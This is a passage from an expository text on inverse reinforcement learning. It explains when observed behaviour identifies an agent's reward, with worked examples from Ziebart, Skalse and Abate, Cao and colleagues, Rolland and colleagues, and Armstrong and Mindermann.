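where η is the step size and the sum runs over all paths. If the model makes more turns than the driver, the weight on turns goes down. We might start with a weight of zero, which makes the three routes equally likely and predicts 2 turns per trip. The difference is 1.4 − 2 = −0.6, so the weight falls, and it goes on falling until it reaches about −1.06. The model then predicts the three routes on 68, 24 and 8 per cent of trips, which gives an average of 1.4 turns. These weights also make the observed trips as probable as this kind of model can. They don't have to reproduce the driver's actual frequencies, though. If the driver never takes the second route, a model that counts only turns will still predict it on a quarter of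 trips.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the maximum-entropy method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features and a map of over 300,000 road segments. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route covered 78.8 per cent of the distance the driver travelled. The fastest route covered 72.4 per cent, the margin method's route 75.3 per cent, and the route from a model that treats drivers as Boltzmann-rational at each junction 77.3 per cent. The improvements were statistically significant, but the 1.5-point gap between maximum entropy and the junction model is small considering how differently the two can explain the same trips.

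Suppose three routes lead to the station, and the first two share their first road. A driver takes each route a third of the time. Under maximum entropy, all three routes have the same reward. But the driver chooses the shared road twice as often as the third route, so under a model that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice at each junction, the third route's reward is lower by ln 2, or about 0.7, at a temperature of 1. We can't determine from the driver's choices which model is right.

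The path formula also needs an approximation when actions have uncertain results, because a path's probability then depends on luck as well as choice. A later version, maximum causal entropy, puts the entropy into the agent's own objective. Skalse and Abate give it as

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ],

where H is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities in a state and α is the weight the agent gives to it. As a possible justification, they describe a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster journey with several connections, because one missed connection would ruin the faster plan. An agent of this kind can favour the worse of two actions if more good plans begin with it. If the two routes with a shared road were each worse than the third by 0.1, a driver with α = 1 would still take the shared road about 64 per cent of the time, ignoring discounting.

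### What mistakes reveal

The Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods allow for mistakes because real agents make them. Mistakes also turn out to be a source of information. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with temperature T, let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The probability of a is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/T), so for any two actions

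ln( P(a) / P(b) ) = ( Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ) / T.

The left side is the log-odds, which we can estimate by counting how often the agent takes each action. The right side is the difference in value, which we could not learn from a perfect agent's behaviour.

In the last section we couldn't tell whether the cat's reward for leaving room 2 was 0 or −2, because it never left. Leaving lowers the cat's total reward by 1 in the first case and by 3 in the second. A Boltzmann-rational cat with a temperature of 1 would stay in room 2 on 73 per cent of steps in the first case and 95 per cent in the second, so a few dozen observations would probably be enough to tell the two cases apart.

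Skalse and Abate prove the general result that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and outcome redistribution, if we know the temperature, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. This is because the log-odds give the loss from each action compared with the best one, and we have already seen that these losses fix the reward up to those two transformations.

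They prove the same for maximum causal entropy, where we can also write down a reward that fits. If we use the agent's optimal value, including entropy, as the potential, the expected reward for an action becomes α ln π(a | s), which is α times the log of the probability that the agent takes that action in state s. Shaping and redistribution can turn every reward that explains the policy into this one.

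Noise helps so much because a random policy provides as many numbers as the reward has left to find. In the earlier example with ten states and four actions, 30 numbers in the reward were left to find, and a random policy has 30 free probabilities, three in each state.

An agent can be too careful or too erratic for this to work in practice. With a temperature of 0.1, the cat would leave room 2 about once in 22,000 steps if staying were worth 1 more than leaving, and practically never if it were worth 3 more. With a temperature of 100, it would stay on 50.2 per cent of steps in the first case and 50.7 per cent in the second, and we would need tens of thousands of observations to notice the difference. We learn most when the noise is about as large as the differences in value we want to measure.

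### How much of this comes from the noise model?

The exponential formula converts choice rates into values, and a different formula would give different values for the same rates. Suppose a cat goes from room 1 to room 2 on 73 per cent of its opportunities, and stays in room 2 on 99.9 per cent. Under Boltzmann rationality, where the noise follows a logistic curve, the log-odds are about 0.99 and 6.91, so leaving room 2 is 6.9 times as bad for the cat as waiting in room 1. If the noise in the difference between two values is Gaussian instead, the same rates correspond to 0.61 and 3.09 standard deviations, so leaving is 5.0 times as bad.

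| Noise | Value gap at 73% | Value gap at 99.9% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 6.91 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian | 0.61 | 3.09 | 5.0 |

Other curves give other ratios. If we assume only that larger losses make mistakes rarer, we can infer from the two rates that leaving is worse than waiting, but the ratio of the losses could be any number above 1.

We could try to test the curve, because the gap in value between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose a diner picks dish A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C just as often. The diner should then pick A over C 88 per cent of the time if the noise is logistic, and 89 per cent if it is Gaussian. Even if we knew the first two rates exactly, we would need about 4,000 further choices to tell these predictions apart. The curves differ more for very rare mistakes, but we have the least data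 on those, and an agent that made one mistake in a thousand steps might easily have made none or three by chance.

An agent's policy in a single MDP may not provide any test of whether the agent is Boltzmann-rational. Skalse and Abate point out that every policy that gives each action a positive probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward. The cat above fits the logistic model perfectly, but it would fit just as well if its rates came from habit or confusion, so the fit is no evidence that the model is right. Restricting the reward to a few features makes the model easier to refute, but adds another assumption.

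Even with the right curve, we can't separate the temperature from the scale of the rewards. The formula contains only the ratio of the two, so a cat behaves the same way if we double both its rewards and its temperature. The theorem assumes we know the temperature. If we don't, we also can't detect positive scaling of the rewards, and we learn as much from the policy as we would from the policy ordering. So if one cat stays in room 2 on 73 per cent of steps and another on 95 per cent, the second may care more about the room, or it may just make fewer mistakes.

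### Working with the whole set

Instead of choosing one reward, an observer can keep all of them and ask what follows. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that most popular methods take an arbitrary member of the compatible set and act as if it were the true reward, without estimating how much harm this might do. They propose to begin with the intended use. Let x be the thing we have to choose, such as a policy or a prediction, and let L(r, x) be what we would lose by choosing x if r were the true reward. We then

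minimise over x the maximum of L(r, x) over all compatible rewards r.

The value at this minimum is the smallest loss we can guarantee. Lazzati and Metelli call it the "uninformativeness" of the data for that use. If this loss is too large, we need more data or must accept a weaker guarantee.

For example, suppose we know that the cat's reward for leaving room 2 is between −2 and 0, and we know its other rewards. We want to estimate how much better going back and forth is for the cat than staying in room 1. The difference in return could be anything from −4.2 to 5.3, so the safest estimate is the midpoint, about 0.5, which may be wrong by about 4.7. If we instead want to build a mechanical cat that does as well as the real one in the same flat, the same observations are sufficient because we can copy the policy. Their uninformativeness for that purpose is zero.

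Abbeel and Ng's method also fits this description, since it looks for a policy that does almost as well as the expert under every possible set of weights. When the aim is to report a reward, though, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error may lie outside the compatible set. If we know that some reward is either 0 or 10, that estimate is 5, which we know is false, so it would be a mistake to read it as a description of the agent.

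The set of compatible rewards can also allow for mistakes without a noise curve. Lazzati and Metelli consider, among other kinds of data, an expert whose policy falls short of the best possible return by at most some amount t. This assumes much less than Boltzmann rationality and leaves a larger set. Further evidence, such as a statement that the expert prefers one course of events to another, can shrink the set, because the true reward must be compatible with all the evidence.

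Worst-case methods still depend on which rewards the observer considers possible. Lazzati and Metelli limit every reward to between 0 and 1. If the cat's reward for leaving could be −1,000, that possibility would dominate our estimate, however implausible it was. A Bayesian would give it a low probability. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no probability distribution over the rewards. I find this more honest when we have no good reason to choose a particular prior, though the answers can be very cautious.

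In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and colleagues consider a machine whose designer has written a reward function by hand and checked it in certain environments. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of those environments. If the machine later meets a type of terrain that the designer never considered, many possible true objectives are compatible with the written reward but assign different values to that terrain. The machine is uncertain which objective is right, so it plans to avoid risk. In their experiments, this helped reduce harmful side effects of badly specified rewards.

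## Do observations in other environments settle the reward?

The methods in the last section mostly used behaviour from a single environment. We could instead watch the agent in several, as we did when we offered Ruth lotteries and saw Nell plant in a dry summer.

### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh distinguish representational ambiguity, which comes from how we write a reward down, from experimental ambiguity, which comes from observing too little. Their rewards depend only on the state, so representational ambiguity is only the choice of scale and zero point. If two rewards differ in any other way, their optimal policies differ in some environment, which an experimenter could in principle find.

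A constant reward fits the results of any series of experiments, so Amin and Singh require a method to find the right answer only when the agent's reward is not constant.

They illustrate experimental ambiguity with a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y on the way. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. In one layout, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x at least 11. If its discount factor is 0.8, seven extra steps reduce a reward's value by a factor of about 4.8, so y must be worth at least a fifth as much as x.

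An experimenter who can set any transition probabilities needs few experiments. Suppose there are 16 rooms. We first join them in pairs, so that an agent in either room can stay or switch, and its choices show which room of each pair is better. Four rounds of this find the best room, and four more find the worst. In every other room, we then let the agent choose between staying for ever and a gamble that sends it permanently to the best or the worst room. By adjusting the odds, we measure each room's reward, as we did Ruth's utility for dish B. We can test all these rooms at once, so seven more experiments, making 15 in total, are enough to locate every reward to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

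No real experimenter has this much control. Amin and Singh also simulate an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 by 10 grid, where one square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. They tried 1,300 ways of inferring the rewards from a single maze, and even the best misjudged some square by more than 5. For repeated experiments, they propose always choosing the maze guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of possible rewards. They prove that this greedy rule achieves nearly the same guaranteed reduction as the best possible strategy, with only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

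### Learning from surprises

An observer often can't choose the environments. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a machine that performs a series of tasks for the same person. The person's reward in each task is the sum of a known part, such as a reward for parking the car, and an unknown part that never changes, such as a wish not to block the neighbours' cars. The machine proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates the right behaviour.

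The machine keeps an ellipsoid that contains every unknown reward still possible, and acts as if the reward at its centre were the true one. Each surprise shows that the truth lies in one particular half of the ellipsoid. The machine then draws the smallest new ellipsoid around that half, which is always smaller than the old one. If the unknown reward has d components, each between −1 and 1, the total number of surprises is at most

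2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε).

For ten components and a tolerance of 0.01, this limit is about 1,570 surprises, regardless of how many tasks the machine faces or who chooses them. Amin and colleagues also prove that, for any method, the worst-case number of surprises is at least proportional to d ln(1/ε).

This bound limits the machine's mistakes but doesn't ensure that it learns the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the machine can copy the first demonstration, never surprise the person again and learn nothing more. But if no possible task could still surprise the person, every component of the machine's estimate must be within ε of the truth. The person also has to check the machine's work in every task, because the machine learns nothing from a mistake that goes unnoticed.

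The machine can identify the reward much faster if it chooses the tasks. It can keep the environment fixed and vary only the known reward, much as someone could measure how much a cat dislikes a room by varying the amount of food in it. A binary search over the known reward needs a number of tasks proportional to ln(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. The known reward also provides a unit of measurement, which fixes the scale and leaves only the zero point undetermined.

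### Two discount factors

An observer learns little from perfectly optimal behaviour in any one environment, so these methods may need many environments, but agents that randomise reveal more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study the causal-entropy agents of the last section, which maximise reward plus α times the entropy of their choices. They assume that the reward depends on the state and the action, and that the observer knows α.

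For such an agent, one environment leaves a free function of the state. If v(s) is any number we like for each state, the reward

r(s, a) = α ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

explains the policy π, and v turns out to be the agent's value function under that reward. This is the freedom of potential shaping again, so ten states leave ten numbers open. Cao and colleagues explain that behaviour combines what an action brings at once with what the agent expects from the state it leads to, and one policy can't separate the two.

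The cat in the two-room flat shows how a second discount factor separates them. Let g be the cat's immediate gain from going to room 2 instead of room 1, and let k be its gain from starting the next step in room 2 instead of room 1. For the rewards we have considered, neither depends on the cat's current room, and with α = 1 its log-odds of going to room 2 are g + γk.

Under the true reward, which is 1 for each step that ends in room 2, g is 1 and k is 0. Under the shaped reward, which is 19 for entering, −1 for staying and −20 for leaving, g is 19 and k is −20. At a discount of 0.9, the log-odds are 1 under both rewards, so the cat goes to room 2 on 73 per cent of steps. At 0.99, they are still 1 under the true reward but 19 − 19.8 = −0.8 under the shaped one, and the cat would go to room 2 on only 31 per cent of steps. Observing the cat at both discounts gives two equations for the two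 unknowns, g and k.

In general, we observe two policies, π₁ and π₂, that come from the same reward. Each has its own unknown value function, and both must give the same r(s, a), so for every state and action

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) − v₂(s) + γ₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′) = α ln π₂(a | s) − α ln π₁(a | s).

We know the right side from behaviour. The equations are linear in the unknown values, and for the cat at discounts of 0.9 and 0.99 they have these coefficients:

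| Step | v₁, room 1 | v₁, room 2 | v₂, room 1 | v₂, room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Enter room 2 | 1 | −0.9 | −1 | 0.99 |
| Leave room 2 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.99 | −1 |
| Stay in room 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.01 |

Adding the first and last rows gives the same result as adding the middle two, so only three rows are independent and the table has rank 3. With n states there are 2n unknowns, and the highest possible rank is 2n − 1, because adding a constant to every reward never changes the policy. The cat's table reaches this limit, so the observations determine its reward up to a constant. If both discounts had been 0.9, the rank would have been only 2, and the second set of observations would have added no information about the reward.

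Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough if they differ sufficiently in discount or dynamics. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned that condition into this rank test, which a computer can check, and extended it to any number of experts. They tested 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. Two versions of a 100-square grid, which differed in how often moves went astray, also passed.

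A sufficient rank doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. For the cat, k is the change in log-odds divided by the change in discount, so the same error in the log-odds causes a larger error in k when the discounts are closer. After 2,000 steps at each discount, the typical error in k is about 0.8 for discounts of 0.9 and 0.99, but about 7 for 0.9 and 0.91.

A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second discount. Suppose the cat's activity ends at noon and nothing afterwards depends on which room it is in. At the last step, its log-odds of going to room 2 are g, and at the step before they are g + γk. Cao and colleagues prove that one environment with a deadline can determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the final reward is known, the reward for each step doesn't change with time and the agent's actions lead to sufficiently varied visits to the states.

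### What the agent can't influence

Some rewards can't be identified however many experts we watch. Suppose it sometimes rains outside the flat. The cat may love rain or hate it, but nothing it does affects the weather, so its feelings about rain don't affect its choices. Rolland and colleagues call such a variable exogenous. They prove that when there is one, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward, even if the weather differs between their environments and affects the results of their actions.

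This ambiguity may still be harmless to someone who only wants to predict behaviour. Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether every reward that fits two observed experts leads to optimal behaviour in a particular third environment. Every such reward does so if and only if adding a third expert's equations would give no new information about the reward. In a grid with wind from four directions, the reward was never identifiable, but observing four experts who faced different wind patterns was enough to train an optimal agent for any other pattern.

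Rolland and colleagues found the same in a standard economic model of a firm choosing how much to invest as its productivity varies randomly. With 400 states, identification required a rank of 799, and two environments gave only 552. The observations were still enough to predict the firm's behaviour when productivity was far more volatile. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, they recovered the three weights exactly. An economist may have good reason to choose those features, since a firm's accounts report all three, but listing the features of a person's reward is much harder.

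### How far apart are two rewards?

To say how wrong a learnt reward is, we need a measure of the distance between rewards. Comparing the numbers directly would be misleading, because the cat's true reward and its shaped version look very different but rank all policies identically at a discount of 0.9. Skalse and Abate use a family of measures called STARC, for "standardised reward comparison". Their standard version has three steps:

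1. Replace each reward with the smallest one we can reach from it by potential shaping and outcome redistribution, where size is the square root of the sum of squares.
2. Divide the result by its size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in exactly opposite ways. For the cat, the distance between the true reward and its shaped version is 0. The reward with −2 for leaving room 2 has the same optimal policy as the true reward but ranks other policies differently, and its distance from the true reward is about 0.43.

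This distance limits how much we can lose by relying on the wrong reward. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward R₁, and suppose we switch from π₁ to π₂ because a learnt reward R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where d is the distance, the maximum and minimum are over all policies, and U is a constant for the environment. The left side is our regret. Skalse and Abate also prove a bound in the other direction, so that for some pair of policies the regret is at least another constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

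### Using a learnt reward somewhere else

STARC depends on the environment's dynamics and discount factor, so two rewards can be identical by this measure in one environment and opposite in another. Suppose we learn the shaped reward from a cat with a discount of 0.9 and give it to a mechanical cat with a discount of 0.99. Starting in room 2, its possible returns are:

| Policy | True reward | Shaped reward |
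|---|---|---|
| Stay for ever | 100 | −100 |
| Leave for one step, then return and stay | 99 | −99.2 |
| Leave for good | 0 | −20 |

The mechanical cat leaves room 2 for good, although the real cat's reward would still make the mechanical cat stay. The shaping terms cancelled over time only because their discount matched the agent's. At a discount of 0.99, they leave a penalty of 20 × (0.99 − 0.9) = 1.8 for every step that ends in room 2. The true reward for such a step is 1, so the shaped reward is now equivalent to a reward of −0.8. It ranks all policies in the opposite order to the true reward, and its distance from the true reward is 1.

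Outcome redistribution causes similar trouble when the probabilities change. The cupboard door was equally likely to open or stay shut when the cat scratched at it, and we couldn't tell three pairs of rewards apart. Suppose someone oils the hinges, and the door now opens nine times in ten:

| Door opens | Door stays shut | Average at even odds | Average at 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
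| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| −8 | 10 | 1 | −6.2 |

If the cat can get 0 by walking away, and nothing later depends on the door, it keeps scratching under the first two pairs and stops under the third.

Skalse and Abate consider optimal, Boltzmann-rational and causal-entropy agents observed in one environment, with rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the next state. They prove that if the new transition probabilities differ at all, even in a single state, then for any observed policy, some rewards that fit it are as far apart as possible under the measure. The same holds if the discount factor differs at all, provided the agent's actions have some effect on what happens next.

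Their example is a grid in which every move is slippery, so an agent trying to go right lands one square to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each of these results. Another could give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both average 1 when the agent tries to go right. If the floor dries and every move works as intended, the first reward makes the agent go right and the second makes it go left.

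These are worst cases, and the smaller the change in the environment, the more extreme the rewards have to be. The shaped reward in our example keeps the cat in room 2 for any discount up to 0.95. To reverse its behaviour at 0.901, we would need a potential of more than 1,000 for room 2, and so a penalty of more than 1,000 for leaving a room that is really worth 1 per step. Observers who have good reason to exclude such rewards need worry less about small changes. But that reason has to come from outside the observed behaviour, because the extreme rewards fit it perfectly.

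### Why both sets of theorems are true

The hopeful and the discouraging results differ in what they allow the reward to depend on and in how much the observer sees.

| Source | Reward depends on | Environments observed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | State | Any the experimenter wants | Scale and zero point |
| Cao and colleagues | State and action | Two, sufficiently different | Zero point |
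| Skalse and Abate | State, action and next state | One | Shaping and redistribution, at least |

The more obvious difference is that we observe a second environment. Cao and colleagues agree that observing a single environment determines the reward only up to an arbitrary function of the state. The cat's shaped reward fails at a discount of 0.99 because we never observed the cat with that discount.

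The form of the reward matters just as much when the dynamics change. As we saw, a single reward for scratching leaves nothing to redistribute, but to apply it to the oiled door we have to assume that the cat cares about scratching and not about whether the door opens. If the cat instead gets 2 for an open door and 0 for a shut one, oiling the door raises the average reward for scratching from 1 to 1.8, so no single number is right for both doors. A method that assumes a single number may find no reward that fits, or may find a wrong one.

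We can learn more from a second door even if the reward depends on the outcome. If we knew that scratching was worth 1 at even odds and 1.8 at nine to one, we could solve for the rewards of 2 and 0. The ambiguity from potential shaping would remain, because with a fixed discount, shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged under any dynamics. For the same reason, this ambiguity would do no harm unless the discount changed.

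### Agents with another kind of discounting

All these results assume that the agent multiplies rewards by the same factor for each step of delay. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting often describes people and other animals better. In a simple version, the agent divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example in which a person can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise at the next step for −16, and receive 30 at the step after that. Before buying, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 and prefers it to going home, which is worth 0. After buying, the person values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and prefers to go home.

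Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals. With any other kind, it is not obvious which policy counts as optimal, because someone who buys a gym membership intending to use it may prefer to go home when they reach the door. Skalse and Abate define three behavioural models that deal with this differently. They prove that observations of an agent with non-exponential discounting generally don't contain enough information about its reward to identify the correct optimal policy. An observer who assumed exponential discounting might see someone buy a membership and go home, and wrongly infer that they value buying the membership for its own sake.

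### What an observer can vary in practice

A theorem can assume two discount factors, but an experimenter can't set a cat's discount factor. We could look for two cats with different discount factors, but we would have to know both factors and assume that the cats want the same things. For people, that assumption seems doubtful, since someone who is more patient may well have different goals too. An experimenter can, however, imitate a lower discount factor by ending the session at random with a known probability, provided that what happens afterwards doesn't depend on where the agent was when the session ended.

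Changing the dynamics is easier. A psychologist can rebuild a maze, and a car company can ask the same driver to cross different terrain. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert whose environment changes over time, as environments constantly do in economics and finance. This works only if the expert's reward stays the same and the expert has adapted to each change. If the hinges were oiled yesterday and the cat still expects the door to stick, its scratching reflects the old odds. The observer also needs to know the new transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in these can make the rank test misleading, so they give a stricter version that allows for a known margin of error.

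Some environments are too dangerous or too rare to test an agent in. We could learn how much a driver values speed over safety by watching them on roads with very different accident risks, but it would be wrong to build the most dangerous of those roads just to measure this. An observer then has to extrapolate from milder conditions. Every method here also assumes that we know the behavioural model. If we have to infer that model too, some ambiguity remains however many environments we observe.

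## Can an agent's goals be separated from its mistakes?

Hugh says he wants to diet, but every afternoon, when a colleague puts out cake and apples, he eats cake. Most people who know him would say that he wants to be healthy but gives in to temptation. He may instead like cake more than he minds his weight, and talk about dieting because his doctor expects it. We see only his behaviour, which depends on both his wishes and how he turns them into actions. We could infer his wishes from his behaviour if we knew how he turns them into actions, and we could see where he goes wrong if we knew his wishes.

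The methods so far dealt with this by fixing the behavioural model in advance. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can infer without fixing that model.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann write the behavioural model as a function p, called a planner, which contains all of the agent's skill, bias and weakness of will. The pair (p, R), where R is a reward function, is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the environment and the complete policy, and they let a state include everything that has happened so far. In Hugh's case, we would know what he eats in any kitchen after any kind of day, and what he would answer if someone asked about his diet.

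Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some model turns R into π. To prove it, let p be the model that returns π whatever the reward is. Then p(R) = π for every R.

We can see by counting how little we learn from behaviour alone. Suppose Hugh makes a single choice between cake and an apple. Ignoring ties, he has two possible preferences, and there are four possible models of how he chooses: take what he prefers, take the other one, always take cake, and always take the apple. Of the eight pairs of preference and model, four lead to cake. Hugh prefers cake in two of them and the apple in the other two. So if we start by assuming that all four models are equally likely whatever he prefers, seeing him choose cake doesn't change our opinion about his preference. The same is true for any finite list of rewards and policies, because every reward leads to the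 observed policy under the same number of models.

For a Bayesian observer, the probability of a policy given a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all models p. Without a prior over models, P(p), this likelihood has no value. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

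Experiments can't remove this ambiguity, although they could for the optimal agents that Amin and Singh studied. Putting Hugh in a new maze would show how he behaves there, but the theorem already assumes that we know this. His statements about dieting don't settle the matter either, because they are part of his policy, and we would still have to model whether he makes them out of honesty, politeness or self-deception.

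### Explanations that nobody would accept

Some compatible pairs are sensible, and others are degenerate, meaning they fit the behaviour perfectly but only by copying it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that we can build from any policy.

One explanation treats the agent's behaviour as a reflex. Its model of the agent produces the policy π for every reward, and it sets the reward to 0 everywhere. Under this explanation, Hugh eats cake at four without wanting anything.

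Another explanation treats Hugh as a greedy optimiser, who always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for the action his policy takes in each state and 0 for any other action. Hugh never makes a mistake, because he wants to do exactly what he does. Kreindler and Jameson used cross terms to explain every control law in the same way.

The last is a greedy minimiser, who always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, so in this case Hugh chooses each action because he hates it.

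We can also reverse a sensible pair. For any model p, let −p be the model that treats each reward as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π,

and the pair (−p, −R) fits whenever (p, R) does. Hugh brushes his teeth, wears a seat belt and eats cake. On the usual explanation, he wants to be healthy and slips up over cake. On the reversed one, he wants to be ill and is hopeless at it, except at four o'clock.

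All five explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, but they would give a friend who wanted to help Hugh very different advice.

| Explanation | Behavioural model | Reward | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed dieter | Pursues his goals, except when he sees cake | Good health | Move the cake |
| Reflex | Acts the same whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
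| Greedy optimiser | Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for what he does, 0 otherwise | Keep everything as it is |
| Greedy minimiser | Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what he does, 0 otherwise | Make him do something else |
| Reversed dieter | Works against his goals, except when he sees cake | Poor health | Buy more cake and hide his toothbrush |

### Why simplicity doesn't help

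When theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this principle does not rule out the reversed dieter.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about as long as the list of results. K(p, R) denotes the complexity of the pair (p, R).

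Take the simplest pair that fits Hugh's behaviour, whatever it is, and the shortest program that outputs it. We can turn this into a program for the reflex by adding a few instructions: apply the model to the reward, which gives the policy π, then output "always return π" as the new model and 0 as the new reward. The greedy pairs need only slightly different instructions. If c is the length of the longest set of extra instructions, then

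K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c.

The complexity of the degenerate pairs is therefore within c of the minimum. A single short instruction turns (p, R) into the reversed pair (−p, −R) and back, so the complexities of these two pairs also differ by at most c.

Suppose each extra bit of program halves the prior probability of an explanation, as in the usual simplicity prior. Let the simplest compatible pair take a million bits and let c be 200. If the sensible explanation takes 1,000,500 bits, the reflex is at least 2³⁰⁰ times as probable under the prior. But if the sensible explanation is the simplest, the reflex could be up to 200 bits longer, which would make it up to 2²⁰⁰ times less probable. The theorem about degenerate pairs is therefore a serious problem only if the sensible explanation is more complex than those pairs.

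The reversed pair is harder to rule out. The bound allows a difference of 200 bits, but in most languages the difference is probably tiny, since "seek the highest" and "seek the lowest" are about equally long, as are "health is good" and "health is bad". Even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. We could penalise slow programs as well as long ones. This seems to count against the greedy pairs, because a greedy model has to run the policy once for every available action to find the one with a reward of 1. But if the model receives the reward as a program, it can find the policy inside that program and run it just once. Preferring simple rewards would not help either, since the reflex has the simplest reward possible, and neither would preferring simple models, since the greedy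 ones are simple. We could require the model and the reward to be about equally complex, which excludes all three pairs. But then we can treat Hugh as a reflex on some days and a greedy optimiser on the others, and divide the days so that the model and the reward are about equally complex.

### What is proved and what is argued

The theorems establish that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum complexity and that the reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is far from the minimum, and their arguments for this are mostly qualitative.

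A sensible account of a person's biases would have to contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to say how strong such effects are for every product and every person. It would also depend on judgements on which people differ. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which answers to the Allais paradox are rational, sometimes changing their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of inferring goals from behaviour without finding one.

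These arguments make it likely that the sensible explanation is long, but it can still be the shortest one available, because human behaviour is complicated and every program that reproduces it will be long. If Hugh's brain contains something like a set of goals and a flawed procedure for pursuing them, the shortest program for his behaviour might use both. The reflex explanation would then contain the sensible one, plus a few extra instructions.

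The best reply concerns the size of the weak-willed dieter's mistakes. Every pair determines how much the agent loses by its action in each state. This loss is always zero for the reflex and the greedy optimiser, and the same at every step for the greedy minimiser. For the dieter, it is large at four o'clock, zero when he brushes his teeth, and varies across thousands of other situations. If no short program can compute these losses from the policy, the sensible pair must contain them as well as the policy, so it must be longer.

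The conjecture depends on that "if". A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, called the equivalent assumption in an earlier draft strong and unjustified, but was convinced by a later explanation. The reviewer also asked for an upper bound on the constant c, because a result that holds to within c means little if c is large.

The constant also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible explanation of Hugh and every other explanation takes millions of symbols. An explanation's complexity in any two languages differs by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their theorems only for "reasonable" languages, which they define as those where the extra instructions are short. They admit that there is no settled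 general definition of a reasonable language. Still, anyone who designs a language to make the sensible explanation short must already know that explanation, so designing one is not a way to find Hugh's goals.

### Why physicists can ignore the same problem

If the argument works for goals and mistakes, it seems to work for physics too. We could explain everything that has ever happened either by laws of nature acting on initial conditions or by an empty beginning and a single law that lists every event, but few people think this makes physics impossible.

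*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay about the paper, explains why the two cases differ. No observation could distinguish general relativity from a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as relativity predicts, and an engineer could use either to correct satellite clocks. Two theories of Hugh's preferences can also make identical predictions. Either can be used to predict what he will eat tomorrow, but anyone who wants to give him what he values has to choose between them.

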